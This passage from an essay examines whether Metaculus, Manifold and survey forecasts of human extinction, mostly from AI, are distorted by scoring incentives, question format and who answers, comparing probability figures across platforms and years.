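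The mismatch looked larger still in 2024 or later, when the direct figure was 0.3%. On one calculation, the answers in the catastrophe series implied a 12.2% chance that the population would fall by 95% by 2100. By October 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction after a fall below 400 million, also a drop of about 95%, at 22%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.7% risk of extinction, nine times the direct figure.

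More recent answers are more consistent with each other. In October 2025, the forecast on jzima's question was 1%, and forecasts on related questions were 33% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 27% for AI being the cause of one. The series' early 2025 figure for the share of AI catastrophes that kill at least 95% of people was 50%, and the figure for extinction after such a collapse was 22%. Multiplying these gives 0.33 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.22, or 1.0%. This covers only AI, but other causes would probably add little. The answers became more consistent mainly because the estimates being multiplied fell. The figure for AI as the cause had been 40% in early 2025, and the figure for extinction after a collapse had been 40% in jack's calculation.

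The incentive account does not explain why the earlier mismatch disappeared two years later, though it would explain the mismatch itself, since points lose their value only at the final step.

Multiplying medians can also create a mismatch when everyone answers honestly. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One gives 10% and 50%, another gives 50% and 10%, and the last gives 50% for both. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the three people's own estimates for the whole chain are 5%, 5% and 25%, with a median of 5%. The problem is worse on Metaculus because different people answer each question. Only 44 people had answered the question about extinction after a collapse.

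Jack also pointed to a conditional question that had the same resolution criteria as the 2100 question but a higher figure. Metaculus had asked how likely extinction would be depending on whether OpenAI solved the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) by the end of June 2027. The average of the two answers, weighted by the chance of each condition, should equal the unconditional figure. If the unconditional figure is 1.4% and OpenAI has a 5% chance of success, the risk if it fails can't be above 1.47%. A much higher figure would therefore be a mistake or a sign that different people had answered the two questions.

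A gap between the two questions would not be a sign of poor incentives, because extinction would cancel the reward on both. Jack didn't give the size of the gap, and it may not have lasted, since the conditional question on Metaculus had a community prediction of 1% in December 2024.

Similar errors appear in markets on smaller disasters, where plenty of people would survive to collect their winnings. On Manifold, a user called scrooge mcduck created markets on AI disasters of different sizes before 2029. In early 2025, a disaster killing at least 10,000 people had a price of 56%, and one killing at least 1,000 had a price of 55%. The larger disaster can't be more likely, and anyone could have profited from correcting the prices, but fewer than 15 people had traded in each market. If errors like this persist where traders have good incentives, a small inconsistency between extinction questions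 is weak evidence that those questions have bad incentives.

### The lower figures from better forecasters

Metaculus has also calculated an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and corrects for past errors in calibration. This aggregate implied a 3.7% risk of near-extinction (a 95% fall in population), compared with 12.2% for the community prediction under the same calculation.

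The obvious explanation is that people who forecast elections and economic data well also forecast catastrophes well. They may be better at noticing how many things must go wrong before 95% of humanity dies, and less swayed by a vivid story.

The track-record aggregate could instead favour people who play for points. Someone who studies the scoring rules and answers to earn the most points will often end up with a good record. On ordinary questions, this person reports their true beliefs because doing so earns the most points. They depart from those beliefs only when extinction is possible. If this explained the whole gap, the better forecasters would need to weight points after a near-extinction about 27% as heavily as the community does.

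The correction for calibration could lower the figure even if no forecaster was skilful or cynical. Events in Metaculus questions have tended to happen less often than forecasters expected, particularly in long-range forecasts. An algorithm fitted to resolved questions to correct for this would also lower forecasts of catastrophe, whether or not those were too high.

Some of the gap was present on a question where incentives hardly matter, the risk of a catastrophe killing 10% of people. In about 2021, the community put this risk at 24%, and a Metaculus employee said the track-record aggregate was lower, though above 14%. Nine out of ten forecasters could expect to survive such a catastrophe, so playing for points gave them almost no reason to answer low. Skill or recalibration must explain that difference, and probably explains part of the larger one for near-extinction.

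The evidence that skill leads to lower forecasts is mixed. In the tournament, accuracy on questions that had resolved by September 2025 had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed four forecasters or groups that the organiser of another contest had named as especially good: Samotsvety (a forecasting team), Metaculus, and possibly Peter Wildeford and Ezra Karger. The first three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, and the commenter did not know Karger's estimate. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that overlapping communities could explain the pattern.

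Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing individual forecasts, which Metaculus shares with some of them. If the better forecasters were trying to earn points, their forecasts should cluster at the 0.1% minimum on extinction questions but not on questions about equally unlikely events that leave survivors. If they were just more sceptical, their forecasts should be low on both.

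### Rewards that survivors can collect

Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 offer some support for the incentive account, since a market planned to end early stood at 13% when an ordinary one stood at 5%. A longer-term market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, pays according to the probability that experts in 2100 think should have been given in 2023 to an AI disaster before 2075, so traders can be paid for a high answer without anyone having to survive extinction. Its price was 38% in September 2025, almost three times the 14% on Manifold's ordinary market about AI wiping out humanity by 2100 in June 2026.

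The different dates of the two markets probably don't matter much, because Manifold's extinction prices have been nearly flat across deadlines. If the traders were predicting the judgment of a panel of survivors, the price should be below their own estimate of the risk, because survival makes the most alarming theories look less likely. The gap between the traders' beliefs could therefore be larger than the gap between the prices.

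However, only 17 people had traded in the market about the experts' verdict, compared with 814 in the ordinary one. The smaller market's definition of disaster also includes fates worse than extinction and excludes humans voluntarily becoming something else. Someone who thought 38% was far too high would have no financial reason to correct it, because they would have to wait more than seventy years. The two markets differ in the direction the incentive account predicts, but a few worried traders could have produced the same result.

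### Forecasts that nobody scores

If scoring makes people understate extinction, people who receive no score should give higher answers. According to a comment on Manifold's market about the next large survey of AI researchers, the median probability that researchers gave to "extremely bad outcomes" such as extinction was exactly 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the mean fell from about 14% to 9%. All these figures are higher than the 1% or 2% on Metaculus.

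The definitions differ, though. The survey questions mostly cover permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and many people think humans could lose control of the future without dying out. The same person could honestly give a low number on Metaculus and a higher one in the survey.

The comment also argued that respondents were drawn to 5% as a round number that means small but not negligible. The median had not moved between the surveys, even though AI had improved enormously. The unscored answers were also logically inconsistent. In 2023, AI researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI than to the same outcomes caused by AI in any way, even though the second category includes the first.

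The closest comparison uses the same outcome, because lbiii's question has the tournament's threshold for extinction:

| Group | Reward for accuracy on this question | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Almost none | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | Points, if anyone survives | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Almost none | 3% |

Metaculus users, the group with the scoring incentive, gave an estimate between those of the AI experts and the superforecasters. A weight of about 0.65 would explain their lower answer if they shared the experts' beliefs, but they would be overstating the risk fivefold if they shared the superforecasters' beliefs. AI also advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2025, which may have raised everyone's estimates.

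Extinction estimates seem to depend much more on who answers than on whether the answers are scored. In February 2026, 59 people from the community that works on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Another commenter on the tournament suggested that ordinary academics willing to spend months debating extinction would also be an unusual group, more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas. None of these people were scored on whether they were right about extinction, and their medians still differed greatly.

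Shendruk (2026) objects more broadly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign", because no method can measure the chance of an event that has never happened and combining hunches doesn't create data. This is a fair criticism of precise estimates. But even hunches can show the influence of incentives, if the same people give different ones when the reward changes.

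An unscored forecast can still benefit the forecaster. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that forecasts can enhance a reputation even when they don't come true. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson, for example, did well by heavily advertising his successes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that ranged from 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. People who state a probability in public may have stronger motives to misstate it than an anonymous Metaculus user has, so public estimates are a poor standard of honesty for measuring the effect of scores.

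### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect comes from the form of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, answers given as odds were about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. A low weight would have to be about one in a million to produce a change that large.

One explanation is that people expect different ranges of numbers from percentages and odds. They usually see percentages in contexts such as elections, where most numbers are between 5% and 95%, and long odds in lotteries. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that many people wanted to say that extinction was possible but extremely unlikely. To them, 0.1% feels low, but the same probability written as "one in a thousand" feels high.

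An employee of the institute said that the effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, and the commenter replied that it could still be enormous. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' ten thousandfold, the employee would be right, but the published medians would still be unreliable. Nobody had tested the effect of the format on either group. The superforecasters did, however, use very small numbers where they thought them appropriate, such as 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030.

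Another participant in the discussion suspected that the examples shown with the question mattered more than the format. They suggested giving some people a list of tiny percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and others a list of high odds, such as one in two for a coin toss. If the percentage group gave the lower answers, the examples would be the cause.

Metaculus asks for percentages and accepts nothing below 0.1%, which probably raises the figure on the 2100 question. Giving little weight to points received after extinction would lower it. The 1% could be close to what users believe because both effects are small, or because both are large and happen to offset each other. An answer of 0.1% is a thousand times too high for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million, but it is also the best answer for someone who wants points and gives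 no weight to those received after extinction.

### How forecasts respond to news

Changes in a forecast may be more reliable than its level. If a forecaster's weight stays the same, the odds they report are a constant fraction of the odds they believe, so if the odds they believe double, the odds they report double too. The exceptions are people already at the 0.1% minimum, who would stay there unless their best answer rose above it, and people who never come back to update.

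Forecasts on Metaculus have responded to events. Between June 2022 and September 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the track-record aggregate for near-extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. The figures for nuclear war and biotechnology stayed at 0.06% and 0.07%. Forecasters playing only for points would have had no reason to distinguish between the causes.

The last dated figures for extinction by 2100, from November 2025 on Metaculus and June 2026 on Manifold, are too old to show a reaction to the public alarm that followed Evan Hubinger's statement on 8 September 2026. That alarm could otherwise have been another test, because updates prompted by fear of looking complacent would suggest a role for reputation, particularly if they faded once attention moved on.

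The four AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's project made their forecasts on 10 September, two days after Hubinger's statement. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people at 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100. Without forecasts from the same models a week earlier, these numbers can't be used to tell whether the statement had an effect either. Hubinger's statement contained an opinion but little new evidence about AI, so an unchanged forecast would not necessarily have been a sign of neglect.

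### Whether agreement means the bias is small

In an online debate about AI risk, one participant argued that extinction markets can't be very biased, because their prices are close to the results of expert surveys. The figures from Metaculus, Manifold and the surveys were all about 5–10%, and since Manifold uses play money, most of its traders were presumably answering in good faith. The participant added that forecasts gain most of their accuracy from the first ten or so people, so even a small survey of experts should do nearly as well as a market.

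If traders were strongly motivated to buy NO, prices should be far below the survey answers. They were not, which is some evidence against a large effect of low weights on Manifold. But traders lose a lot by waiting, which could have hidden such an effect by discouraging them from buying NO. A larger group also cancels out only errors that differ from person to person, so adding people does not correct an error caused by a misleading incentive they all share.

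The other side of the debate replied that the market was probably just acting as a poll, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's collection of AI markets described such markets the same way. If traders buy shares to express an opinion, market prices should resemble surveys of people with similar opinions, even if the market's payments give traders no reason to be accurate. If prices and surveys agree, that would then be evidence that most traders were sincere, but not that the market had added anything to the survey.

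The agreement has also weakened. In 2025 and 2026, Manifold put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 14%, Metaculus put the chance of the human population falling below 5,000 at 2%, and the last two surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5%. Manifold's figure is higher than the survey medians, whereas low weights would make it lower. Metaculus's figure is lower, and a weight of about 0.4 would explain the whole difference if its users and the surveyed researchers held the same beliefs about the same outcome. But the researchers were also counting disempowerment, so the true weight could be much closer to 1.
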